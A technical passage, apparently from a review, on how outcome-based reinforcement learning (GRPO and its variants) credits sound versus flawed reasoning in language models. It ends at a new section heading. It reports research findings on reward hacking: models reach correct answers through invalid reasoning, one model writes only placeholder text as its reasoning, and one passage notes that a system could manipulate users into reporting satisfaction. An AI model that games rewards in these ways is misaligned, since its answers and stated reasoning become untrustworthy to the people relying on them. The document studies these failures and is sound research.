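Wen and colleagues' assumption holds throughout this example. The response "1, 1" always succeeds, and all other responses taken together succeed less often on both prompts, so "1, 1" has a positive average advantage. It still becomes rarer. This happens because the model can make the pair more likely only by making each 1 more likely, and most responses that contain a 1 also contain a 2 and fail. Real language models are less restricted because they can adapt each step to the ones before it. But they also use the same parameters for many different chains, so a positive average advantage for sound chains does not guarantee that they become more common.

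In other problems, the correct step's advantage is too small to matter. Barzilai and colleagues consider a model that reads a string of plus and minus ones and must learn which ones to multiply. Any wrong selection still gives the right product half the time, so a correct choice at one position helps only if all the other choices are correct too. For a string of ten and a model that starts by choosing at random, a correct choice at one position makes success only 1 + 1/512 times as likely as a wrong choice does. Credit favors the correct choice on average, but the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the length of the string.

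Barzilai and colleagues doubt that ordinary reasoning problems are like this, because a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely. They prove that training finds the correct chain of steps if each wrong step at least halves the chance of success compared with a correct one, however long the chain is. The number of updates needed grows with the square of the chain's length.

Developers can change a step's advantage by changing the training problems. Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find inputs for which a given string function produces a given output. The model could work backwards through the function (which they call derivation) or try out whole inputs. Trying inputs is valid but inefficient, so the experiment tests which strategy training favours, not whether training favours sound reasoning. On problems like those in training, the model used derivation 85% of the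 time. On a harder set with unfamiliar functions that change the string's length, it used derivation 48% of the time on average over three runs, and its accuracy was 5.3%. Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with ones that have a single solution, where derivation has a clearer advantage over trial and error. Accuracy on familiar problems stayed about the same. On the hard set, derivation rose to 93.3% and accuracy to 21.7%, although the reward still depended only on the answers.

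### Small groups and problems without a sound chain

Wen and colleagues assume large groups, but developers often use only 8 or 16 rollouts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the exact update for a group of any size. They take the average direction that makes the right responses more likely, subtract the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely, and multiply the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a problem that the model solves half the time, a group of eight gives on average 93% of the update that the large-group formula predicts. For a problem that it solves only 5% of the time, a group of eight gives 54%, mainly because two thirds of such groups contain no right answer and so have no effect. Reaching 95% on the harder problem would take a group of 69.

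Small groups weaken the theorem's effect but do not reverse it. A response's soundness affects its advantage only through its own reward. Right answers never get a negative advantage, wrong answers never get a positive one, and the advantages in a group add up to zero. So in any group of two or more, whichever class of response, sound or unsound, is right more often has the higher average advantage. In the example with 20% sound chains, groups of eight give average advantages of +0.90 for sound chains and −0.22 for unsound ones, instead of +0.97 and −0.24.

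The effect on flawed reasoning depends on whether the group contains any sound chains. If 20% of the model's chains are sound, 17% of groups of eight contain none, and if only 1% are sound, 92% do. In groups without a sound chain, credit moves from flawed chains that reach a wrong answer to flawed chains that reach the correct one.

GRPO's formula gives these hits more credit when they are rare. Wang, Basu and colleagues point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) that a single right answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 in an evenly split group. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses would give four right answers on average. A group with only one right answer has therefore done worse than chance, but that answer still gets the +3.87 advantage.

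Questions without listed options also allow lucky guesses. Wang, Basu and colleagues sorted the answers to about 7,400 MATH training problems by type, and nearly 56% were of types with a limited number of possible values. About a quarter were whole numbers from −10 to 10. A random guess in that range would be right one time in 21, and at least one of 16 such guesses would be right 54% of the time.

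If every response to a problem is a guess, training doesn't reinforce guessing on average, because correct guesses make it more likely, wrong ones make it less likely, and the two effects cancel. Training does reinforce the particular answer, so the model becomes more likely to answer this problem with 7, say, but no better at deriving it. According to *FAPO*, correct answers reached through flawed reasoning help the model improve early in training, when it can't yet solve many problems properly, but may later keep it from moving on to reliable reasoning.

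Including easier problems is one way to get sound reasoning chains into the sample. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which a model must follow a chain of links in a graph to its end. Outcome rewards are enough for the model to learn an efficient step-by-step method if a large enough share of the training data is simple examples. As that share goes to zero, learning becomes infeasible for long chains.

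### Flaws that do not affect the answer

Some errors, such as a wrong sign when the question asks for an absolute value, don't change the chance of a right answer, so on average training neither reinforces nor discourages them. Each rollout still gives them a positive or negative advantage, depending on the rest of the response, so their frequency can drift up or down.

Skipping a check, such as ruling out zero before dividing by *x*, is a related case. If zero matters in 2% of the training problems, skipping the check lowers the success rate by at most two percentage points. But the model can also make mistakes while writing out the check. If those mistakes turn 3% of responses from right to wrong, an outcome reward will on balance discourage the check.

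In some tasks, the reasoning has little effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting off a model's chain of thought at successive points, making it answer immediately, and comparing the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full chain. If the two hardly differ, the answer was in effect settled before the reasoning began. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzles and exercises. The influence of the reasoning on the answer fell in 19 of them, and in 18 it was close to zero at the end of training.

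The team also tested whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. This became harder in 17 of the 40 tasks. In one task, on rotating and cropping tables of numbers, accuracy improved while the chains of thought shrank to general plans without intermediate results.

Yu and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning had scored low on both measures, the model did better without it, by about 5 percentage points on average. On the remaining tasks, the model did 18 points better with reasoning. Low scores on both measures identify tasks in which an outcome reward has almost no way of correcting invalid steps, though the measures do not test whether the steps are valid. The reasoning improved reliably on both measures only in tasks where training raised accuracy by more than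 50 points.

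## What happens to reasoning quality during training

In theory, rewarding final answers can make sound reasoning more common or strengthen a shortcut. To find out which happens, researchers have to grade the reasoning as well as the answers, preferably before, during and after training.

### School mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used several methods to train a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the team trained it on those that ended in the right answer, then repeated the cycle. Unlike GRPO, this method does not use the wrong answers. In another, the model learned to imitate solutions written by people, which the team counts as process feedback because the model learns from every step.

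At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The final answer was either the most common one or was chosen with the help of a reward model, a second model that scored the solutions. For each system, people then read 200 solutions with correct answers and marked the first major mistake, if any.

| What the model learned from | How the team chose a solution | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
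|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Reward model's scores | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
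| Human-written solutions, then step scores | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The low end of each range counts only the flaws that both raters marked, and the high end counts those that either rater marked.

With majority voting, the model trained only on final answers was about as accurate as the one trained on human-written solutions, but its reasoning was flawed nearly twice as often. One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model calculated six masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the correct answer, 12.

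This gap doesn't show that training on final answers made the reasoning worse, because the table has no error rate for the same model before that training. The table allows a before-and-after comparison only for the model that first learned from human-written solutions. Its flawed share went from 11.4% to 12.1% when the team added training on final answers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

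The reward model in the table learned only from final-answer labels. After each step of a solution, it predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. They caution that mathematics may be a favorable case, because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. In other fields, bad behavior can improve the outcome, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

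### Competition problems

To test their theorem that training favors sound reasoning, Wen and colleagues used two measures. One is the share of right answers whose reasoning is judged sound. The other, CoT-Pass@*K*, is a stricter form of pass@*k*: at least one of *K* responses must have both a right answer and sound reasoning. If *D* of the *G* responses to a problem meet both conditions, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

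and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. In the example with eight attempts at the sum of the primes below 20, three answers were right and two of those had sound reasoning. The share is therefore two thirds. For two responses, ordinary pass@*k* is 64% and CoT-Pass@*K* is 46%.

The team compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model without reinforcement learning, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained with outcome rewards. On ordinary pass@*k*, the base model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew, and sometimes overtook it. This pattern has fed a debate over whether RLVR adds any new ability. On CoT-Pass@*K*, the trained model stayed ahead at every *K* up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, whose answers the base model could not have memorized because they came out after its training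 data ended.

The base model could score without sound reasoning, as it did on one AIME 2024 problem. In the problem, a rhombus has its corners on a hyperbola and its diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every such rhombus. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would make the squared diagonal 960. But it also used the wrong coordinates for a point on the hyperbola, which halved its result to 480, the correct answer.

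An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged every chain of thought three times. The team reported results for chains that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. If the judge passed a flawed chain 20% of the time and its errors were independent, only 0.8% of flawed chains would pass all three times. But three runs of the same model probably repeat some of the same errors, so the real figure is likely higher. The judge's instructions also count missing steps as a flaw, so some of the trained model's lead could come from writing out more of its working rather than from making fewer errors.

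The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. There was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training set contained only math problems with whole-number answers.

To see when the change happens, Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves on about 17,000 problems. They called a problem easy if the base model had solved it at least once in 64 attempts, and hard otherwise. The share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose for both groups from the first steps of training. CoT-Pass@*K* on AIME 2024 improved notably within 20 steps of 16 model updates each.

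But progress was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still had flawed reasoning. By then, an outcome reward can do little to correct the reasoning. If 98% of the answers to a problem are right and 30% of the chains are flawed, then flawed chains reach the right answer 93% of the time even if they produce all the wrong answers, so the reward barely penalizes them. About 72% of groups of 16 responses would also contain only right answers, which gives the model nothing to learn from.

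### Reasoning that does not determine the answer

Yu and colleagues got less favorable results with their two measures. They used 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises.

The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is the one that cuts the chain of thought short. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of the model's final answer after *k* tokens of the chain and *p<sub>T</sub>* the probability after all *T*, then

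$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

Only the second, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), relies on another model, GPT-4o-mini. The software deletes the answer from the chain, and GPT-4o-mini follows the remaining text twice, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise.

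When the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell in 19 of the tasks and SR in 17. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved. The correlation between a task's scores before and after training was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally rose for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B stopped reasoning on a number puzzle called futoshiki. Between the tags meant for its chain of thought, it wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions. The team could raise both metrics with worked examples before training or with an added reward.

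Neither metric tests whether the reasoning is valid, so the response that reached 77 by leaving out 2 and 13 and counting 15 as a prime would probably score well on both. Its answer depends on the list it wrote, and a reader could get 77 by adding up that list, without seeing the question. However, a model that already knows an answer and then writes a flawless derivation gets a low CIR.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside a model during training. They took GSM8K solutions that OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, had got right and planted an arithmetic error in an early step, such as adding 3 to a number. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the error from the model's internal activity at a later step. On their scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For this error, the probe's score stayed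 between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 points they tested during training, with no clear trend, while the model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

A large internal change would have been surprising given such a small gain in accuracy. The earliest version tested had already trained for 200 steps, so the study would have missed an early improvement like the one on AIME 2024. A probe also shows only that information about an error is present, not that the model uses it.

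### Problems on which the reasoning stays poor

Averages can hide problems that never improve. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examines training problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time at the start. It calls a problem unlearnable if the model found the right answer at least once during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce the effect of chance, Chen, He and Zhao trained each model three times and kept only the problems that met this definition in all three runs.

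Unlearnable problems made up 30% of the hard problems for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 22% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 17% for Qwen2.5-3B. The models learned a similar share, at 26%, 32% and 14% respectively. On most of the remaining hard problems, at least one of the three runs never produced a right answer.

GPT-5-mini then graded the reasoning behind Qwen2.5-0.5B's right answers on a scale from 0 to 5. Reasoning on the unlearnable problems scored lower from the start, and the gap widened as reasoning on the learnable ones improved. One unlearnable problem was to find the volume of a region in which *x*, *y* and *z* are all at least zero. Qwen2.5-0.5B described the region as a flat square with two corners at negative coordinates, gave its area as 256 and multiplied that by one eighth to get 32, which is the correct answer.

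The team tested several explanations. To check whether right answers were too rare, they reused earlier ones so that every group of eight contained exactly one. They also trained on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64 and, separately, had the model imitate right answers from a larger model. None of this closed the gap, and relaxing the clipping limit or removing the KL penalty did not help either.

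The unlearnable problems differed from the others in the direction of their updates. For each problem, the team calculated how its right answers would change the model's parameters, and compared this with the changes from other problems. Easy problems changed the parameters in similar directions, but the changes from unlearnable problems had little in common with those from other problems or with one another. Having GPT-5 write similar problems or break the originals into parts helped little. The model learned to solve the parts but didn't get much better at the original problems.

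Chen, He and Zhao conclude that the model represents these problems poorly and that reinforcement learning can hardly repair this. A simpler explanation also fits their measurements. If most of the right answers to a problem are lucky, the model learns nothing from the reasoning behind them that applies to other problems, so their updates would look unusual even if the model represented the problem well. With longer training, rewards on some unlearnable problems rose sharply but accuracy on the separate validation problems fell, which would fit a model that was memorizing answers. All three models are small, and larger ones may have fewer unlearnable problems.

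### Chess, where a program can check each move

Reasoning is easier to check in chess than in mathematics, because a chess program can rate every move, while graders of mathematical reasoning make mistakes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this advantage in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* to study small language models that they had trained from scratch on human games. The models' chains of thought are possible continuations of the game, written as moves rather than words. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model solved chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 only if every move it played matched the solution.

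The team then compared the models' move probabilities before and after this stage on 1,480 puzzles outside the training set, sorted into five difficulty levels. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also more often made the model's top-ranked wrong move more likely while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

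In one of the hardest puzzles, the correct move had almost no probability at first but became the model's top choice during reinforcement learning. A competing wrong move also kept a significant share of the probability.

The model never trained on these puzzles, so it had not been rewarded for making the wrong moves in them. What it learned on other puzzles made those moves more likely. For example, a type of move that often wins in easy positions may be a mistake in a harder one.

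The chains of thought improved in some respects. According to Stockfish, a very strong chess program, the models considered better moves for themselves and predicted better replies from their opponents. They also mentioned the correct move more often and became more likely to play the best move they had considered. But the models mainly looked at more alternatives and did not look further ahead. Even after 1,000 training steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's chains contained the first four half-moves of the solution (a half-move is one player's turn).

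### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between Wen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues comes from their choice of tasks. When Yu and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model on the hardest level of MATH, which is closer to the AIME, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. A model of this size probably can't solve many such problems without writing out the steps, so it has to improve those steps to get more answers right. It can learn to rotate a small table of numbers without writing anything down, and an outcome reward then does nothing to preserve the written steps.

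The two teams also measured different properties, so their results could differ even on the same task. Reasoning can become more accurate while the answer depends on it less. This would happen if a model learned to recall the answers to familiar problems and to write better explanations of them.

The unlearnable problems are harder to reconcile with the theorem. Under its assumptions, it covers every training problem on which the model gives both right and wrong answers, but Chen, He and Zhao found many such problems on which the reasoning stayed poor. Most likely, the groups of sampled answers to these problems almost never included sound reasoning, so training had almost none to reinforce.

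Average reasoning quality can rise even while training reinforces flawed reasoning on hard problems. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time contributes few correct answers, so even if all of them come from flawed reasoning, they barely lower the overall share of correct answers with sound reasoning. Similarly, in the chess results, the moves in the chains of thought improved on average, but the model's preference for wrong moves grew stronger in some of the hardest positions.

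## How averaging and scaling rules distort the credit

On hard problems, many of the right answers can come from flawed reasoning, so it matters how much each response counts in an update. This depends on the reward and on how the training software averages over tokens, scales each group by the spread of its rewards, skips some groups and corrects for updates made since sampling. None of these rules depends on whether a step is valid, but they can change how much credit a lucky answer gets compared with a soundly reasoned one.

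### Dividing by the length of a response

GRPO's original formula averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group, so each token gets the advantage divided by the response's length. If two wrong answers have an advantage of −0.77 and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token gets −0.0077 in the short answer and −0.00077 in the long one. Right answers are scaled the same way, so at an advantage of +1.29, each token gets +0.0129 in a lucky 100-token answer and +0.00129 in a 1,000-token derivation.

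Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called this a length bias and argued that it pushes models towards short right answers and long wrong ones. They found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because the software packs text into sequences of a fixed length.

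Without division by response length, the other influences on a token's credit cancel out on average, leaving only the token's own effect on the chance of a right answer. The division also disrupts this cancellation, because the length isn't fixed until the last token. A token can therefore receive credit for making right answers shorter or wrong answers longer, even if it does not make a right answer more likely.

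This can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a model starts half of its responses with a shortcut and half with a proper derivation. The shortcut gives a quick answer when it works and leads to long, fruitless attempts when it fails. In a large group, right answers get an advantage of +1.11 and wrong ones −0.90, which leads to these averages for the token that starts each approach:

| Approach | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average credit, no length division | Average credit, with length division |
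|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 30%, 100 tokens long | 70%, 1,000 tokens long | −0.30 | +0.0027 |
| Derivation | 60%, 500 tokens long | 40%, 500 tokens long | +0.30 | +0.0006 |

Training would favor the derivation if not for the division, which gives the shortcut more than four times as much credit as the derivation even though the shortcut succeeds half as often. As a result, the shortcut becomes more common and the derivation less common. This reversal depends on the shortcut's wrong answers being much longer than its right ones. If they were equally long, training would still favor the derivation.

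Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found that a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers on MATH-500 and 11,519 for wrong ones. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the averages were 529 and 1,107. Harder problems account for some of this gap because they lead to both longer responses and more mistakes. The example depends on a length gap between right and wrong responses to the same problem, which these averages do not isolate.

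Fatemi and colleagues dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation for why responses grow longer. They point out that a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor, so its effect on the training objective is less simple than the divisor suggests. They instead attribute the growth to how updates affect the special token that ends a response. After a wrong answer, the update makes ending at that point less likely, so the model tends to keep writing, while after a right answer it makes ending there more likely. This would happen with or without the length division. But they also prove that, when two right responses have the same advantage and start with equally likely tokens, the shorter one generally gets the stronger reinforcement. The two teams therefore agree on how a short lucky answer compares with a long derivation.

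Developers have replaced the division in two ways. Liu and colleagues' method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum length of a response. *DAPO* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training system that divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Both rules give equal weight to all tokens with the same advantage in a group, so they again favor the derivation in the example.

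A 1,000-token response then has ten times the total weight of a 100-token one. *HISPO* (2026) describes this as giving longer responses more of the gradient, but the same weighting follows from the basic policy gradient, since the logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens. The ByteDance team wanted this extra weight because they thought per-response averaging kept the model from learning enough from good long solutions, and they saw that it failed to discourage gibberish and repetition in overlong ones.

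As written, though, the DAPO formula moves the length effect from responses to problems. If one group's responses are ten times as long as another's, each token in the longer group gets a tenth of the weight at the same advantage. Tokens therefore count for more on problems that the model answers briefly, whether because the problems are easy or because the model guesses. Dividing by a constant avoids this.

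### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which Dr. GRPO leaves out. In a group of eight, the division has this effect:

| Right answers in the group | Right answer, with division | Wrong answer, with division | Right answer, without | Wrong answer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
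| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

The division triples the credit for a lone right answer but only doubles it in an evenly split group. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very hard and very easy problems gain weight compared with those in between.

Evenly split groups still have the most influence. Bay and Yearick show that the strength of a group's whole update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards under GRPO, and to the square of that standard deviation under Dr. GRPO. A group with one right answer in eight therefore has 66% of the strength of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

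The division also changes what training maximizes. Let *p* be the model's success rate on a problem. Without the division, the expected update points in the direction that raises *p*. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives its exact size as (*G* − 1)/*G* times the gradient of *p*, for a group of *G* responses. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), so dividing by it gives

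$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

The equality holds because the derivative of 2 arcsin √*p* is one over the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, conclude that GRPO, apart from clipping, performs gradient ascent on this arcsine function instead of on the success rate itself. The arcsine function rises with the success rate, but unevenly. Going from 1% to 2% on a hard problem adds 0.083 to it, about four times the 0.020 added by going from 50% to 51%. Going from 98% to 99% also adds 0.083.

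Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the same function and find no reason to prefer it to the plain success rate. For a single problem, the choice doesn't change the best possible result, because any function that rises with *p* is highest when every answer is right. They write that the practical effect is hard to predict when there are many problems. They also show that an older approach, which averages the update over the right answers and ignores the wrong ones, maximizes something close to the logarithm of *p*. Raising *p* from 1% to 2% increases the logarithm 35 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

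There is a case for the division too. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* argues that it works as an adaptive step size, adjusting how far the model moves on each problem. <br>

Dividing by the standard deviation does not change which responses to a given problem gain credit. In the theorem of Wen and colleagues, sound chains still have a positive average advantage as long as they are right more often than flawed ones. The distortion arises between problems, because the division may give more weight to those where luck plays a larger part.

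Suppose flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 5% of the time and sound reasoning always does. A model reasons soundly on 50% of its attempts at one problem and 2% of its attempts at another. Flawed reasoning then produces 5% of the right answers to the first problem and 71% of those to the second. Dividing by the standard deviation of each problem's rewards raises flawed solutions' share of the positive credit across the two problems from 18% to 27%. Flawed responses that end in wrong answers still get negative credit, so the net effect on each problem still favors sound reasoning.

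These figures assume large groups. The distortion is weaker in small groups, because a hard problem often yields no right answer and then has no influence. Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of group size using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They counted a problem as extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. In the large-group limit, the division raises the extreme problems' share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

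The simulation represented each of 6,000 problems by a single adjustable success rate. After 150 steps, the average rate for the quarter of problems that started out hardest was 99% with the division and 88% without it. The extra weight therefore helps with hard problems when only a right answer counts. The simulation could not test whether a language model would make the same gains through sound solutions or lucky ones, because its problems involve no reasoning.

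### Leaving out groups with equal rewards

Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, all the answers would get the same reward in 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64, so those groups would have no effect on the model. DAPO discards such groups and samples more problems until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards.

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine the remaining groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. They compare each response's advantage with the value it would have if the baseline were the true success rate instead of the group's average, at first leaving out the standard deviation. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, a right answer should get +0.95 and a wrong one −0.05. But a group of eight with at least one right answer has an average reward of at least 0.125, so in these mixed groups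 right answers get +0.83 on average and wrong ones −0.145. On easy problems the pattern is reversed, and wrong answers get too small a penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. If the score were calculated from the true success rate of 5%, a right answer would get +4.36, but when it is calculated from a group of eight, no response can get more than +2.65.

The bias is less troubling than the paper's title suggests. The shortfall for right answers arises because each response counts towards its own baseline. Without division by the standard deviation, this multiplies the average update by 7/8 on every problem, which a slightly higher learning rate would offset. The excess penalty for wrong answers makes up for the discarded groups, in which wrong answers get no penalty. Yang and colleagues note that the group average is unbiased if all groups count.

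The effect of discarding groups depends on how the software replaces them. If it draws new problems, as DAPO does, a hard problem still enters the batch only when its group contains both correct and incorrect answers, so its weight relative to other problems stays about the same. If the software instead kept sampling the same problem until it got such a group, a problem with a 5% success rate would count about three times as much, and so would its lucky answers.

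Yang and colleagues propose a correction that gives more weight to hard problems and less to easy ones, based on the model's recent success rate. Adding it to GRPO and several variants raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. But its formula strengthens every right answer to a hard problem, regardless of how the model reached it. It also adds to the weight that hard problems already gain from dividing by the standard deviation.

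### One ratio per token or per response

GRPO multiplies each token's credit by the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. This ratio corrects for changes in the model over several updates from the same batch. Clipping limits the ratio's effect separately for each token. Two tokens in the same response can therefore have different weights, and one can stop being reinforced while its neighbors still are.

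Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the correction should too. In their method, GSPO, which Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models, every token in response *i* gets the same ratio

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

where π<sub>old</sub> is the model that wrote the response and *T<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Clipping then removes the whole response from the update or leaves all of it in. GSPO keeps both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation.

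GSPO is mainly meant to make training more stable. Zheng and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components, called experts, for each token. After one update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response were different, which made the token ratios change sharply. GSPO trained this model properly without the workaround that GRPO needed. It also reached higher scores than GRPO with the same amount of computation, even though the share of tokens it clipped was about a hundred times as large.

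*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) criticizes GSPO's shared ratio for obscuring credit at the level of single tokens. For flawed reasoning, the shared ratio loses little, because GRPO's token ratios reflect how far each token's probability has moved since sampling, and the probabilities in a false statement can move as far as those in a true one. Under GSPO, a false statement in a solution that reaches the correct answer by luck gets the same weight as the true statements around it.

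GSPO's clipping also treats short and long responses differently. Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.0004, which a correct 100-token answer reaches once it has become about 4% more likely, and a correct 1,000-token answer once it has become about 49% more likely. A short lucky answer would therefore stop being reinforced earlier within a batch, which counteracts the larger push that length division gives each of its tokens. Which effect is stronger would depend on the size and number of the updates.

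The ratio may matter less than the clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO with a version that keeps the clipping but drops the ratio as a weight, and their learning curves mostly overlap.

### Experiments with the rules

Liu and colleagues compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with a reward for correct answers. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. The team saw a similar difference in length with a version of Llama-3.2-3B given extra training on mathematical text.

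These results support the prediction about long wrong answers. But Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Other researchers have adopted both changes. *Sample What You Say* (2026), for instance, drops the division by the standard deviation because its method needs the information in the size of the advantage.

The ByteDance team added its techniques one after another and reported an AIME 2024 score at each stage. Averaging over all tokens raised the score from 41% to 42%, and the team kept it mainly because it made training more stable. Discarding groups in which every response received the same reward then raised the score to 50%. The gains might differ if the techniques were added in another order.

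Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, changed the rules more selectively, training OLMo-2-1B on grade-school word problems for 80 steps with two random seeds per variant. One variant replaced the length division with a constant, another was Dr. GRPO, a third removed the group baseline, and a fourth divided by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. Average accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two seeds of the same variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for standard GRPO, so its lead was no larger than the difference between seeds.

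Changing the prompt had a far larger effect. Before training, the model solved 0.08% of the problems with instructions alone and 18.3% when the prompt included three worked examples.

Hou also tested the ratios by making 32 successive updates from each batch. GRPO with clipping and GSPO both matched the run without such delays, while the two variants without clipping lost 3.5 to 6.3 points.

The length rule can distort the credit only slightly in this setting because the responses are short. They averaged 106 to 136 tokens in Hou's longer standard run, compared with thousands for the small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. The effect could be larger on harder problems with longer responses.

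The experiments measured accuracy, response length and stability, but not whether correct answers rested on sound reasoning. It is therefore an inference from the formulas that dividing by length favors short lucky answers and that dividing by the standard deviation shifts credit towards lucky successes on hard problems. Wen and colleagues graded the reasoning of a model trained with DAPO and found it better than the base model's, but they did not compare it with that of a model trained under a different averaging rule. Testing these inferences would require comparing training runs that differ in only one rule, on problems hard enough to produce many lucky answers, and grading the reasoning behind the correct answers.

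## How training settles on the first strategies that succeed

Averaging and scaling rules change how much each sampled response affects training, but a response the model never samples has no effect. Training makes the model concentrate on the kinds of response that have already earned rewards, so a sound strategy that it seldom tries at first may disappear before it earns much reward.

### Why outcome rewards lower entropy

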